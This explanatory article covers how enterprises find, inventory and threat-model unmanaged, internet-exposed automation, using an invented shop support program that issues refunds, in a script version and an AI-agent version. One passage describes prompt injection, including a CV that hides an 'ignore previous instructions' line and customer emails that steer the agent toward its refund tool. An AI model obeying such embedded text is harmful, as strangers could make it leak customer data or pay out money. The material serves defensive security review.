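# Unmanaged, internet-exposed automation: why enterprises reject it, and how they review it, including AI agents

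## The architecture that gets rejected, and the example used throughout

Companies run a great deal of automation, meaning programs that act on other systems without a person starting each action. Examples include a script that copies the day's web orders into the accounts at two in the morning and a program that answers customers' email. Most automation attracts no attention, but enterprise security teams routinely reject programs that the internet can reach, that nobody in the organisation manages, and whose risks nobody has written down.

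To review such a proposal, the reviewer finds out what already runs and who owns it, works out how an attacker could misuse it, blocks strangers' access, and determines where the program should run and which passwords it may hold. Someone then has to decide on the proposal and enforce the decision. Increasingly, the program under review is an AI agent, meaning automation in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. This changes only some of the steps.

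### The terms a reviewer uses

An endpoint is a device at the edge of a network that people work on, such as a support employee's laptop. Unmanaged means outside the organisation's inventory, patching, monitoring and named ownership. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats such things as shadow IT. *Shadow IT*, which it published in 2023, gives the example of a server that an employee brings in to provide a service without approval. A managed endpoint can also run unmanaged automation. A laptop may be in the inventory and fully updated while a script that somebody left running on it appears in no record.

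Internet exposure can be inbound or outbound. It is inbound when strangers can connect to the program, for example at a web address where it waits for a mail provider to announce new messages. It is outbound when the program reads from or sends to the open internet, as a script does when it fetches a supplier's price list from a public web page. A firewall that blocks every incoming connection does not remove outbound exposure. Reading email also exposes a program, since anyone can write to a published address. In a passage about administrators' machines, the NCSC's 2019 paper *Security architecture anti-patterns* treats any device that browses the web or reads external email as untrusted.

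A trust boundary is where data or commands pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. One example is the point where a customer's email enters a support program, since anyone can write anything in an email and the customer database is inside the boundary. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, the 2002 edition of the textbook *Writing Secure Code* doesn't include the term, but the 2003 edition defines it. A year later, Swiderski and Snyder's *Threat Modeling* used a dashed line to separate two parts of a system with different trust levels.

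A secret is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system. A mail provider, for example, gives messages to any program that presents the mailbox's token. A thief who copies a token leaves the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than the theft of a laptop.

A threat model is a written account of what a team is building, what can go wrong, what the team does about it and whether that is enough. These points closely follow the wording of the four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto. For the script that copies orders at night, half a page would be enough. The script moves order data between two systems. Someone could alter a file on the way, or the script could run twice and duplicate every order. The team compares totals each morning, and a named manager has agreed that noticing a mistake the next morning is soon enough.

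### Where "anti-pattern" comes from

Andrew Koenig coined the word "antipattern" in 1995 in response to *Design Patterns*, a well-known book of reusable solutions for software designers. He wrote that an antipattern gives something that "looks superficially like a solution, but isn't one", a definition reprinted in the Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary*. The NCSC's 2019 paper credits Koenig but defines the term slightly differently, as a repeated but ineffective solution to a common problem. Both parts of the idea apply to automation on somebody's laptop. Reviewers keep seeing it, and people keep proposing it because it does answer the mail.

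The NCSC lists six anti-patterns:

- administering a system from a less trusted device
- layered defences that an attacker can go around through the management network
- two firewalls in a row that do the same job
- rebuilding one's own data centre in the public cloud
- remote access for suppliers that nobody limits or watches
- systems that nobody can patch because they may never stop

Unmanaged, internet-exposed automation without a threat model combines several faults that standards and official guidance condemn separately, though it is not itself an entry on that list. The NCSC's *Asset management* says that knowing what assets an organisation has is fundamental to effective security controls. The anti-patterns paper tells designers to keep management interfaces, the connection points through which people administer or command a system, away from untrusted networks. NIST's *Security and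 Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US standards institute's catalogue of controls, rules out embedding unencrypted static passwords and keys in applications or access scripts.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists threat modelling among the things an organisation should have in place before it introduces AI agents. ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The NCSC repeated the advice in August 2026, saying that firms should model the threats to an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services before deployment (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

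This leaves a reviewer with no single line in a single standard to cite. An applicant who moves the passwords somewhere safer has met the complaint about passwords and can fairly ask what is still wrong. The reviewer has to explain what the faults do together, which is easiest to see in a particular case.

### An invented example

The following example is an invention, with round numbers. The support team of an online shop runs a program on one employee's laptop.

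- The program has a public web address. A tunnelling service relays calls from that address to the laptop, and the mail provider calls it whenever a customer writes.
- It handles 300 customer emails a day.
- It can read 40,000 customer records and issue refunds of up to 200 euros each.
- It holds three tokens that never expire, one for the mailbox, one for the customer database and one for the payment system. They sit in a settings file next to the program.
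- The security team has no record of it, and there is no threat model. The employee who wrote it keeps it going.

For the team, the program is a success. If a person needs five minutes per email, handling 300 a day would take 25 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Nobody meant any harm, either. NCSC guidance attributes most shadow IT to employees who struggle to do a task with the approved tools, sometimes because the process for requesting better ones is slow. It advises against blaming them, because when an employee is punished, colleagues stop mentioning their own workarounds.

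The program can open far more customer records than its work requires. Three hundred emails come from at most 300 customers, whose records make up 0.75 percent of those it can open. Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, would keep the other 39,700 records closed on any given day.

The program comes in two versions. Version A is a fixed script. It looks for an order number in the email, checks whether the warehouse has booked the return, and if so refunds the price up to the 200-euro limit. It passes everything else to a person. Version B is an AI agent. Its language model has three tools, for looking up customers, sending mail and issuing refunds. The employee wrote it a page of instructions in ordinary English, and the model chooses which tool to use for each email.

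Software of this kind is easy to get. OpenClaw, the subject of analyst firm Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, is an assistant that people install on their own hardware and connect to services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. It forwards their instructions to a language model and can act on them with access to files, commands and a browser. Many enthusiasts have bought a small desktop computer just to keep it running. Forrester thinks employees will inevitably try such assistants at work. The closest available figure comes from Microsoft research, which found that 71 percent of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (2026). That figure covers AI tools in general, so it is a poor guide to how many people run an agent that can pay out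 money.

The two versions differ most in what the text of an email can do. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the NCSC, describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data.

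Barring a bug in the code, a customer who writes to version A can supply little more than an order number, while one who writes to version B has some chance of steering the model towards the refund tool. Security specialists call a program like version B a confused deputy, because someone with fewer privileges than the program can induce it to act for them. David C favours a rule from a discussion on X: a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Version B breaks this rule as it stands, because a stranger with an email account is not allowed to issue refunds.

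### Why the faults compound

In *How the NCSC thinks about security architecture* (2018), Crowther names four goals for a secure design: make it hard to break in, limit the damage if someone does, make the service hard to disrupt, and make a break-in easy to detect. The program on the laptop meets none of them. It is easily disrupted because it stops when the employee shuts the lid or leaves the company. An attack shows how it fails the other three goals.

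Suppose an attacker who has never heard of the shop finds version A's public address through an automated scan of the internet. The small web server behind that address has a flaw. Its maker released a fix eight months ago, but nobody has installed the fix because the program isn't in anyone's inventory. The attacker gets in and can run commands on the laptop. If the laptop held nothing of value, the company would only lose the afternoon it took to wipe it.

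But the three tokens in the settings file let the attacker read 40,000 customer records and issue refunds from any computer that can reach those systems. Because the tokens never expire, wiping the laptop or installing the missing fix doesn't end the access. Someone has to know the tokens exist and revoke them.

How long this takes depends on management, and this program has none. Even someone who did check the logs would see the program's usual account looking up customers and paying refunds, as it does all day. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar problem with a purchasing agent. An attacker takes over the agent's privileges, and detection is delayed because the audit logs look legitimate. Another of their scenarios resembles the support team's program. An agent that sorts support tickets is given broad access at start-up, and an attacker compromises a scheduling component, then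 moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Both scenarios are illustrations rather than real incidents. The agencies write that such design choices compound identity and privilege risks, but they don't quantify the effect.

These risks compound because their effects multiply. The expected loss is roughly the chance of a break-in, times the damage an intruder can do in a day, times the number of days until somebody stops the intruder. Exposure raises the chance, stored secrets raise the daily damage, and missing management raises the number of days. If a design is five times worse on each count, its expected loss is 125 times higher.

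In the example, an intruder who issued 300 refunds a day at the 200-euro limit would take 60,000 euros a day. If an alarm goes off on the first evening, the loss stays near that sum. If the employee is away and nobody notices for two weeks, it reaches 840,000 euros. The chance of a break-in is the least certain of the three numbers, and Crowther concedes that judging how hard a flaw is to find and exploit is "more an art than science". The factors also affect one another. Missing management lengthened the delay, and it had already made a break-in more likely by leaving the web server without its fix.

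Every online shop has a public address, and plenty of systems that nobody proposes to shut down contain old passwords. The support team could reasonably raise both points, but they don't settle the matter because the risk factors multiply. A public address adds little risk when the program behind it holds nothing valuable. The multiplication also helps the team, because bringing any one factor close to zero shrinks the overall risk, so a reviewer can suggest changes instead of only refusing.

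An attacker can also get into Version B by emailing the support team. This requires only the team's email address and would work even if the web server had no flaws or the public web address were closed. The NCSC warned, in a post covered by Infosecurity Magazine, that an attacker who exploits an agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held.

The missing threat model doesn't let an attacker in by itself, but it means that nobody chose to accept the risk. Companies accept risks all the time, and Crowther aims for a system that is "secure enough" while still meeting its users' needs at a sensible cost. A head of support who had seen the figures might have lowered the refund limit and gone ahead. The agencies call for that kind of choice in their checklist, advising organisations to build in only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks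 the owner accepts. Shadow IT might pose no risk or a critical one, and in the NCSC's words the organisation "simply doesn't know" which.

In the example, nobody has written down whether the payment system enforces the 200-euro limit or only the program on the laptop does. If only the program does, an intruder holding the payment token can ignore the limit.

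## Finding the automation that already runs, and its owner

Nobody proposed the support team's program to the security team, so a review that waits for proposals would have missed it. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a widely used set of security controls, writes, "Enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have." A reviewer therefore begins with an inventory, a list of what runs and who is responsible for it.

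If the program isn't listed, the shop's security staff can't patch it, find its owner or cut off its access. Meanwhile, CIS notes that attackers continuously scan companies' internet addresses for unprotected machines.

### What the controls require

CM-8, the inventory control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to document an inventory that "accurately reflects the system", includes every component and counts none twice. Components include software as well as hardware, so a script belongs in the inventory. The organisation decides how often to review the inventory.

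NIST's enhancements to the basic control are more useful against unmanaged automation than the control itself. One requires staff to update the inventory whenever they install or remove something. Another requires the organisation to detect unauthorised components automatically, then cut off their network access, isolate them or notify someone. Others require it to record who is accountable for administering each component, by name, position or role, and to assign the component to a system, with someone acknowledging the assignment. NIST warns that unassigned components "may be unmanaged, lack the required protection, and become an organizational vulnerability".

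CM-11 requires an organisation to set a policy on software that users install themselves, enforce it and monitor compliance. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* sets the monitoring frequency to "continuously" for cloud services that US agencies use. NIST's examples of permitted installations are updates and programs from an approved app store, and its examples of prohibited ones include software of unknown or suspect origin. A downloaded assistant such as OpenClaw clearly falls under this control. A script that an employee wrote herself doesn't fit the examples well, so a company that wants its policy to cover such scripts should say so explicitly.

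CIS requires separate inventories of devices (Control 1) and software (Control 2). The device inventory records each machine's name, hardware address, network address (if fixed), owner, department and whether the company approved it to connect. The software inventory records each title, publisher, date of first use and business purpose, plus a decommission date where appropriate. CIS also requires companies to review both inventories at least every six months, and to deal with unauthorised devices weekly and unauthorised software monthly. All but the smallest programmes must also scan for new devices daily.

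Home-made scripts are missed here too. Control 2 covers all software, but its first safeguard specifies "all licensed software", and the employee's script has neither a licence nor a publisher. CIS also scores an inventory by the share of detected devices that appear in it. If the shop's scans find 100 devices and all of them are on the list, the score is perfect, even though one is the laptop that pays out refunds.

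AI agents are harder to list because they are rarely a single component. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) describes them as spanning accounts, endpoints, data stores and connections to other services. An inventory that lists the laptop, the mailbox and the payment account separately would not show that one program connects them.

### Where to look, and what each search misses

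There is "rarely a single source of truth" for an inventory, according to the CIS text on Control 1, because the IT department doesn't install everything. CIS suggests combining network scans with login records, security software logs and purchase orders.

Microsoft has published seven searches for OpenClaw and related software. They run on records that Microsoft's security products collect from a company's machines and cloud services, and most cover the previous 30 days.

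The first search checks records of the programs started on each machine for OpenClaw, or its former names Moltbot and Clawdbot, in the file name or launch command. The results list the time, device, user account, folder and full command. A second version does the same for cloud workloads. Microsoft advises checking each result against the list of approved pilots, so the search is most useful to a company that already keeps such a list.

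Searching by name is quick and produces few false alarms, but the shop's program has no well-known name. The same records would show it as a general-purpose programming language running a file that the employee named herself. A reviewer could instead look for any script that runs for days on a support laptop, but many of the results would be harmless. Neither search covers machines without the company's monitoring software. According to VentureBeat, the company's security tools record nothing when OpenClaw runs on employees' personal hardware.

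Three more searches examine what the software does or adds to itself:

- One lists the skills that people installed for OpenClaw, meaning add-ons with code from outside sources, and puts those found on the fewest devices first.
- Another looks for bursts of new extensions in a popular code editor.
- A third finds agents that started a command shell or a download tool, which Microsoft considers uncommon in an agent's expected operation.

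Another way to find running automation is to check for listening ports, the numbered connection points where programs wait for others to connect. Microsoft's search lists the ports that agent processes opened. If outsiders can reach a port that should be private, the advice is to isolate the machine and replace the credentials the agent used.

The shop's program might look harmless in such a list. The tunnelling software on the laptop connects out to the tunnelling company, then passes incoming calls to the program from inside the laptop. So the program can receive messages from anywhere on the internet even if its port refuses every direct connection from other machines. VentureBeat reports a similar problem in OpenClaw installations behind a relay, where outside requests appeared to come from the machine itself.

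The operating system's list of scheduled tasks is the obvious place to look for a script that copies orders at two in the morning. A reviewer can collect these lists from every managed machine. None of Microsoft's seven searches does so, although the company names scheduled executions among the ways an attacker keeps control of an agent. The lists omit both programs that run all the time and wait for a call, such as the shop's, and schedules that employees set up inside online services.

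An enterprise can find a program through the program's permissions, even if it runs on a computer at home. Many online services use a standard called OAuth, which lets users authorise an outside app to read their mail or files without giving it their password. Microsoft's search for these apps lists only those with high privileges. It shows each app's publisher, what the app may do, whether an administrator consented and how many users did. The search requires an additional Microsoft product, and it won't show a token that someone copied by hand from the settings page of an unrelated payment service.

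The shop can probably find unknown programs fastest by starting with the systems worth protecting. The administrators of the mailbox, customer database and payment system can each list the active tokens and ask who uses them. A token that nobody can account for points to an unknown program. This method fails when several programs share a token or when a program uses an employee's login.

Records of outbound traffic show which addresses a machine contacts. Connections to the tunnelling company would stand out on a support laptop, and version B also sends the text of each email to a language model provider. But a person chatting with a model may contact the same provider, and VentureBeat notes that an agent's traffic looks like ordinary encrypted web traffic to firewalls protecting web applications. If the employee works from home without going through the company's network, its network logs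 won't contain the traffic.

Finally, a reviewer can search from outside, as attackers do. VentureBeat reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the title of OpenClaw's control page under the software's earlier name, and got hundreds of results within seconds. VentureBeat recommends that companies run such searches against their own internet addresses. Those searches wouldn't find the shop's program, because its public address belongs to the tunnelling company.

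Even a determined outside search is incomplete. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including certificate records, software registries and internet-wide scans, to look for public MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. It confirmed 640 servers, whereas a scanning company had estimated more than 21,000 two months earlier.

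No technical search replaces asking people. A reviewer who asks the head of support how the team gets through 300 emails a day may hear about the program in five minutes, if employees don't expect punishment for building it.

### Why periodic lists miss short-lived programs

A program that someone puts online to try out an idea may last only days, far less than the four years a laptop may stay in an inventory. Padilla confirmed 464 public MCP servers on July 21, 2026 and tried them again on July 24. By then 193 (41.6 percent) were unreachable, and 25 servers that had not been in the earlier group had appeared.

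Padilla suggests several causes, including temporary previews on hosting platforms, test systems that developers automatically start and remove, and laptops going offline. An unreachable server may not have been deleted, since it could be down for an hour or have moved to a new address with the same flaw. The figure also comes from one researcher's comparison of two scans, which covered public servers rather than the programs inside a typical company. Padilla reads the turnover as a sign that developers deploy without security review, but his scans only tested whether servers could be reached, not whether anyone had reviewed them.

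Turnover was lower among the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on July 21. Only nine of them, or 22 percent, were missing three days later. He thinks the dangerous ones may last longer because real work depends on them. That is plausible but not established with so few servers, though it is still a reason not to wait for risky programs to disappear on their own.

Infrequent reviews will usually miss a short-lived program. One that exists for three days has about a 1 in 60 chance of being present on the day of a twice-yearly review, and a 3 in 7 chance of being caught by a weekly scan. A daily scan would find it if the machine is switched on and reachable. CIS acknowledges that this is difficult to ensure for laptops that join a network and then disappear, and for cloud machines that are shut down or paused.

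Staff can get around this problem by keeping a history of events instead of only checking what is present today, which is why Microsoft's 30-day search can find an agent that ran for one afternoon. They can also add a program to the inventory when it starts, as NIST's enhancement on installations and removals proposes. If the company's hosting platform creates the entry whenever it starts a program, the inventory doesn't depend on a scan happening while the program is running. A program on an employee's laptop bypasses that platform, so the company still has to search for it.

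### How often companies find agents they did not know about

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 82 percent had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, and 41 percent said it had happened several times. The agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51 percent), where the shop's program would also belong.

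Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Accounts of the main finding also differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) counts respondents who had found at least one agent or workflow that security or IT did not previously know about. That could include a simple automated workflow that IT had approved without telling security. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post for Token Security, describes agents or workflows created entirely without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. According to the press release's headline, 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported what they had discovered, sometimes months earlier.

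In the same survey, 68 percent reported high confidence in their view of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance considers this confidence misplaced, and for some respondents it surely is. But a company with good search tools would also be likely to discover agents it hadn't known about, so it could accurately report both high confidence and such a discovery. The survey can't distinguish companies that search well from those that find an agent by accident.

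Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found less confidence among security executives. In the survey, finalised in June 2026, about 47 percent of 306 executives agreed with the statement "I know where my agents are", and fewer than 30 percent agreed strongly. Okta, which sells identity management products, presents this as confidence in identifying *all* agents, which is a stricter claim than the one respondents were shown. A third of the respondents worked in Britain and a quarter in Japan, so the result is a weak guide to other countries.

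Even some of the agents that companies know about have no clear owner. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the agent security company Zenity commissioned, only 15 percent of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

Comparing what organisations expected with what was found is more informative than asking how confident they are. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) describes research by ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, in which 74 percent of organisations were running more AI tools than they had expected. Among those that had predicted five or fewer, 30 percent had at least 16. However, these figures cover AI tools of every kind, many of which may only produce text.

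All four surveys come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. Their findings agree well enough to justify looking for unknown agents before assuming there are none, but they don't show how many a particular company has, or how many of those could move money.

### The minimum record

Once a reviewer finds a program, six fields are enough to start with. Most of them come from the controls above. CIS asks for an owner, a business purpose and, where appropriate, a decommission date, while NIST adds machine names and, in a separate control, the location of information. Microsoft advises companies to check which identities an agent uses and what those identities may do. For the support team's program, the entry could look like this:

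| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of support; the employee who wrote the program maintains it |
| Purpose | Answers about 300 customer emails a day and refunds returned orders (version A: fixed script; version B: AI agent) |
| Host | The employee's laptop, with a public web address through a tunnelling service |
| Identity | Three tokens that never expire, for the mailbox, customer database and payment system, in a settings file next to the program |
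| Data | Incoming email and 40,000 customer records; can also issue refunds of up to 200 euros each |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the entry, unless the owner renews it |

The employee who wrote the program is the natural person to ask about it, but she is a poor choice as its only owner. She may leave, and she probably can't decide whether the shop should keep paying refunds automatically. The head of support can make that decision, but he should confirm that he accepts the role of owner, as NIST's enhancement on assignments suggests. Otherwise, he may first learn during an incident that he owns the program.

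The identity field records where the tokens are stored but not the tokens themselves, because otherwise anyone who could read the inventory could use them to issue refunds.

Companies are most likely to neglect the last field, the expiry date. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59 percent of respondents reported clear documentation of what their agents are for, but only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring them. When the expiry date arrives, someone still has to delete the program and revoke its tokens.

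Sometimes nobody claims a program. CIS gives a company up to a month to remove unauthorised software or document an exception, which is a long time to leave a payment token active. If the company revokes that token first, the refunds will stop but the program will keep answering email, and whoever depends on the refunds will probably get in touch.

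## Writing the threat model

The inventory entry for the support team's program lists its owner, tokens and data. The threat model adds how someone could misuse the tokens or data and what would stop them. Ideally a team writes one before it builds anything. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says that adding security during design is much cheaper and less risky than adding it afterwards. The shop's program is already running, so its team has to start from what the employee built.

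Fifteen practitioners wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto in 2020, and the team can answer its four questions in order. They cover what the program is, what threats it faces, how the team will respond, and whether that response is good enough. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, had introduced the questions in a textbook, according to Tufts University. His version in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) ends with "Did we do a good job?" The manifesto's "good enough" suits a reviewer better, because no useful program is free of risk.

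The employee who wrote the script can't answer all four questions alone. The head of support knows what a wrong refund costs, and the payment system's administrator knows which limits that system enforces. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mix of roles, based on interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. Developers, a product owner and an architect usually worked together, guided by someone from the security team.

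### What are we working on?

Teams usually answer this with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements of a basic diagram: external entities (people and systems outside the program), processes (the programs that do the work), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The team then marks the trust boundaries.

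For a small program, a written description works too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research by Mbaka and others, who found that descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking whether an analysis was complete. Here is the data flow for version A, the fixed script:

1. A customer sends an email to the mail provider.
2. The mail provider calls the public address, and the tunnelling service relays the call to the script. Trust boundary: the public address, because anyone on the internet can make such a call.
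3. The script reads its three tokens from the settings file. Trust boundary: the laptop, because the employee also browses the web on it and any program she starts can read the same file.
4. The script fetches the email and picks out the order number. Trust boundary: the email text, because a stranger may have written it.
5. The script looks up the order in the customer database, which also records whether the warehouse has booked the return. Trust boundary: the customer database, because it holds 40,000 records and the script needs one.
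6. If the warehouse has booked the return, the script tells the payment system to refund the price, up to 200 euros. Trust boundary: the payment system, because it can't distinguish the script from anyone else who holds the token.
7. The script replies to the customer, or passes the email to a person.

The script is the only process here. The settings file and the customer database are data stores, and the customer, mail provider, tunnelling service and payment system are external entities.

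When writing the list, the employee may not know whether a refund always goes back to the card that paid for the order. If it does, a thief with the payment token can profit only from orders that he or an accomplice placed. If the token also allows payments to a new account, he can send the money to any account he chooses.

In larger organisations this step can take up much of the meeting. One practitioner whom Verreydt and colleagues interviewed said the documentation his team received was "almost never up-to-date", and another resented spending the start of each session correcting the diagram. The shop's employee wrote the whole script herself, so she should be able to describe it in a few minutes.

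### What can go wrong?

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, prompts a team to look for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: someone pretends to be another person or system.
- Tampering: someone changes data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: someone does something and can deny it, because no record proves otherwise.
- Information disclosure: data reaches someone who should not see it.
- Denial of service: someone makes the system unavailable or too slow to use.
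- Elevation of privilege: someone gains abilities that nobody gave them.

It is the most common approach among companies that model threats. In a community survey covered by Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, 88 percent of respondents said it was part of their company's strategy.

For version A, the team can ask about all six kinds of threat at each of the five trust boundaries, which makes 30 questions. Many have quick answers, and several lead to the same weakness. The number grows quickly in bigger systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a small or medium-sized company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It had 46 elements, including 27 data flows, so asking about all six kinds of threat for each element would take 276 questions. To shorten the work, STRIDE maps each type of element to the threats that usually matter there,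 such as information disclosure for data stores.

This table covers the main threats to version A:

| Threat | Boundary crossed | Consequence | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a stranger writes in with another customer's order number | Email text | The reply reveals that customer's order | Reply only to the email address on the order | Someone who has taken over the customer's mailbox can still pass as the customer |
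| Tampering: malware edits the script so that it skips the return check | Laptop | The shop pays refunds for goods that nobody sent back | Run a reviewed copy of the script on a machine that nobody uses for browsing | That machine's administrator could still change the script |
| Repudiation: an employee copies the payment token, refunds a friend and denies it | Payment system | The payment log shows only the script's account | Log the email and order behind each refund on a separate server, and compare the two logs every morning | The comparison reveals the refund but may not identify the employee |
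| Information disclosure: malware copies the settings file | Laptop | A thief can read 40,000 customer records until someone revokes the token | Keep tokens off the laptop, and let the script's account see one order at a time | An intruder on the new machine could look up orders one by one |
| Information disclosure: an intruder uses the script's database access to copy every record | Customer database | The shop has to tell 40,000 customers about a leak | Limit the account to 500 lookups a day, and alert the security team when it reaches the limit | Up to 500 records leak before anyone reacts |
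| Denial of service: a stranger floods the script with calls | Public address | 300 emails a day wait for staff, about 25 hours of work | Have the script collect mail on a schedule, and alert the team when an email has waited an hour | A flood of emails would still delay replies |
| Elevation of privilege: a stranger exploits a flaw in the web server and runs commands | Public address | The stranger gains the employee's access and all three tokens | Remove the web server and the public address | A flaw in the code that reads email could still let someone in |
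| Elevation of privilege: a thief uses the payment token to exceed the script's refund limit | Payment system | Refunds have no ceiling if only the script enforces the limit | Have the payment system enforce 200 euros per refund and 5,000 euros per day | The shop can lose 5,000 euros a day until someone notices |

Version B would need more rows, because an email can also steer its language model.

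STRIDE is a list of attacks, so a team that uses nothing else can overlook accidents. For example, if the mail provider notifies the script of the same email twice, the script might pay the refund twice without any attack. The question "what can go wrong?" covers this case, and the fix is to have the script record which orders it has already refunded. Even for attacks, Scandariato and others found STRIDE relatively slow, and analysts who used it still missed threats, according to a summary by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

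### What are we going to do about it?

The table has more controls than the support team can introduce in a week, so the team has to rank them. Suppose version A pays 40 refunds on a normal day, averaging 50 euros each, for a total of 2,000 euros. A daily limit of 5,000 euros would leave room for busy days and cut the two-week loss in the earlier example from 840,000 euros to at most 70,000, however the intruder obtained the token.

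If the payment system offers such a limit, it should come first, because it is quick to set and works against several threats. Removing the public address stops strangers from reaching the web server but doesn't stop malware the employee picks up while browsing. Neither change protects the customer records, so the database limits come soon after.

A team that starts from familiar security measures can spend its effort in the wrong place. Encrypting the laptop's disk, for example, is a sensible precaution against theft, but it changes none of the eight rows, since malware reads the settings file while the laptop is running. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard* and found that some began with protective measures. A few of those developers never checked whether a threat called for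 the measures.

The team also has to decide whether to reduce each remaining risk in the last column further, stop doing whatever creates it, or accept it. If the head of support accepts a possible loss of 5,000 euros a day, the team writes his name and the date next to that row.

### Did we do a good enough job?

There is no agreed test for when a threat model is finished. In the organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied, sessions usually ended when nobody could think of new threats or the group had covered every element. A stricter test for the shop is whether each trust boundary appears in at least one row and someone has tried out each control. For example, the payment administrator can attempt a refund of 201 euros in a test account. If the refund goes through, the refund limit is not being enforced.

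Someone who did not design the program should then check the work. A penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission, can also show what the team missed. One of the Dutch practitioners proposed comparing its results with the threat model to find wrong assumptions. A penetration test would be expensive for a single script, but a company that already tests its payment system could include the script's account in that test.

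### What a reviewer lacks without a threat model

Without a threat model, a reviewer has no stated assumptions to test. The employee may believe that the payment system enforces the 200-euro limit, but unless she writes that down, the reviewer won't know to check it.

Without the table, the reviewer also has no basis for ranking controls. If asked what the team must fix, he can only list every measure in the company's security standard or refuse the whole program. Both answers are hard to defend to a support team that has found a way to save 25 hours of work a day. With the table, he can ask for a refund limit this week and a new machine next month.

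Finally, no named person has accepted the remaining risk, which gives the reviewer a good reason to say no. If he approves the program anyway and money disappears, people will reasonably treat his approval as acceptance of that risk, although he doesn't run the support team and can't weigh the loss against the team's workload.

Practice PW.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) covers designing software to reduce security risks. Its first task is to "use forms of risk modeling", with threat modelling as one of three examples, alongside attack modelling and mapping the places where an attacker could get in. A reviewer can therefore cite PW.1 when asking for a written risk analysis, but not for a STRIDE table in particular.

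Two related tasks are just as useful to him. PW.1.2 is to record risks and design decisions, including, for example, the response to each risk and the reasons for any approved exception. PW.2.1 is to have the design reviewed by qualified people who were not involved in it, by automated checks, or by both. NIST describes the framework as a basis for planning rather than a checklist, and says most of its practices are relevant to any software development. That would include a script an employee wrote for her own team.

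NIST's December 2025 draft, *SSDF Version 1.2*, keeps version 1.1's wording on risk modelling and adds an example in which software makers share their threat models with customers under controlled conditions. NIST planned to publish the final text by March 31, 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed 1.1 as the final version in May.

### Evidence that threat modelling helps

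The most detailed field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling there in 2017 and tracked its effects for 120 days (*The Battle for New York*, 2018). Twenty-five people, 37 percent of the workforce, completed the study. Most were technicians, and none had applied a threat-modelling method before.

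The participants used Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, rather than STRIDE. A participant names the organisation's objective, finds the asset on which everything else depends, and works out what could stop that asset from functioning. The participant then lists who or what could cause this, including accidents, and writes a defence plan. Each person took a one-hour class, then applied the method to their own job in an individual session. The analysis took 37 minutes on average.

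The participants produced 147 protective measures. By their own account, 33 percent were new, 31 percent would improve something the organisation already had, and 36 percent were already in place. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats in them, but considered only 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one measure.

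Stevens and colleagues then measured the results of three of the changes:

- The organisation required a second login step for 80 accounts. Attackers tried to take over seven privileged accounts, and the new step stopped them at five.
- It installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines that it had not monitored before. The software detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- It invited outside researchers to look for flaws in a public web service for 24 hours. They found three, which staff then fixed.

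The five accounts are the most persuasive result. The attackers failed at the second step, which suggests they already had the passwords, and those accounts had no second step before the study. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. New monitoring software would have detected them no matter who suggested installing it, and nobody knows how many would have done damage.

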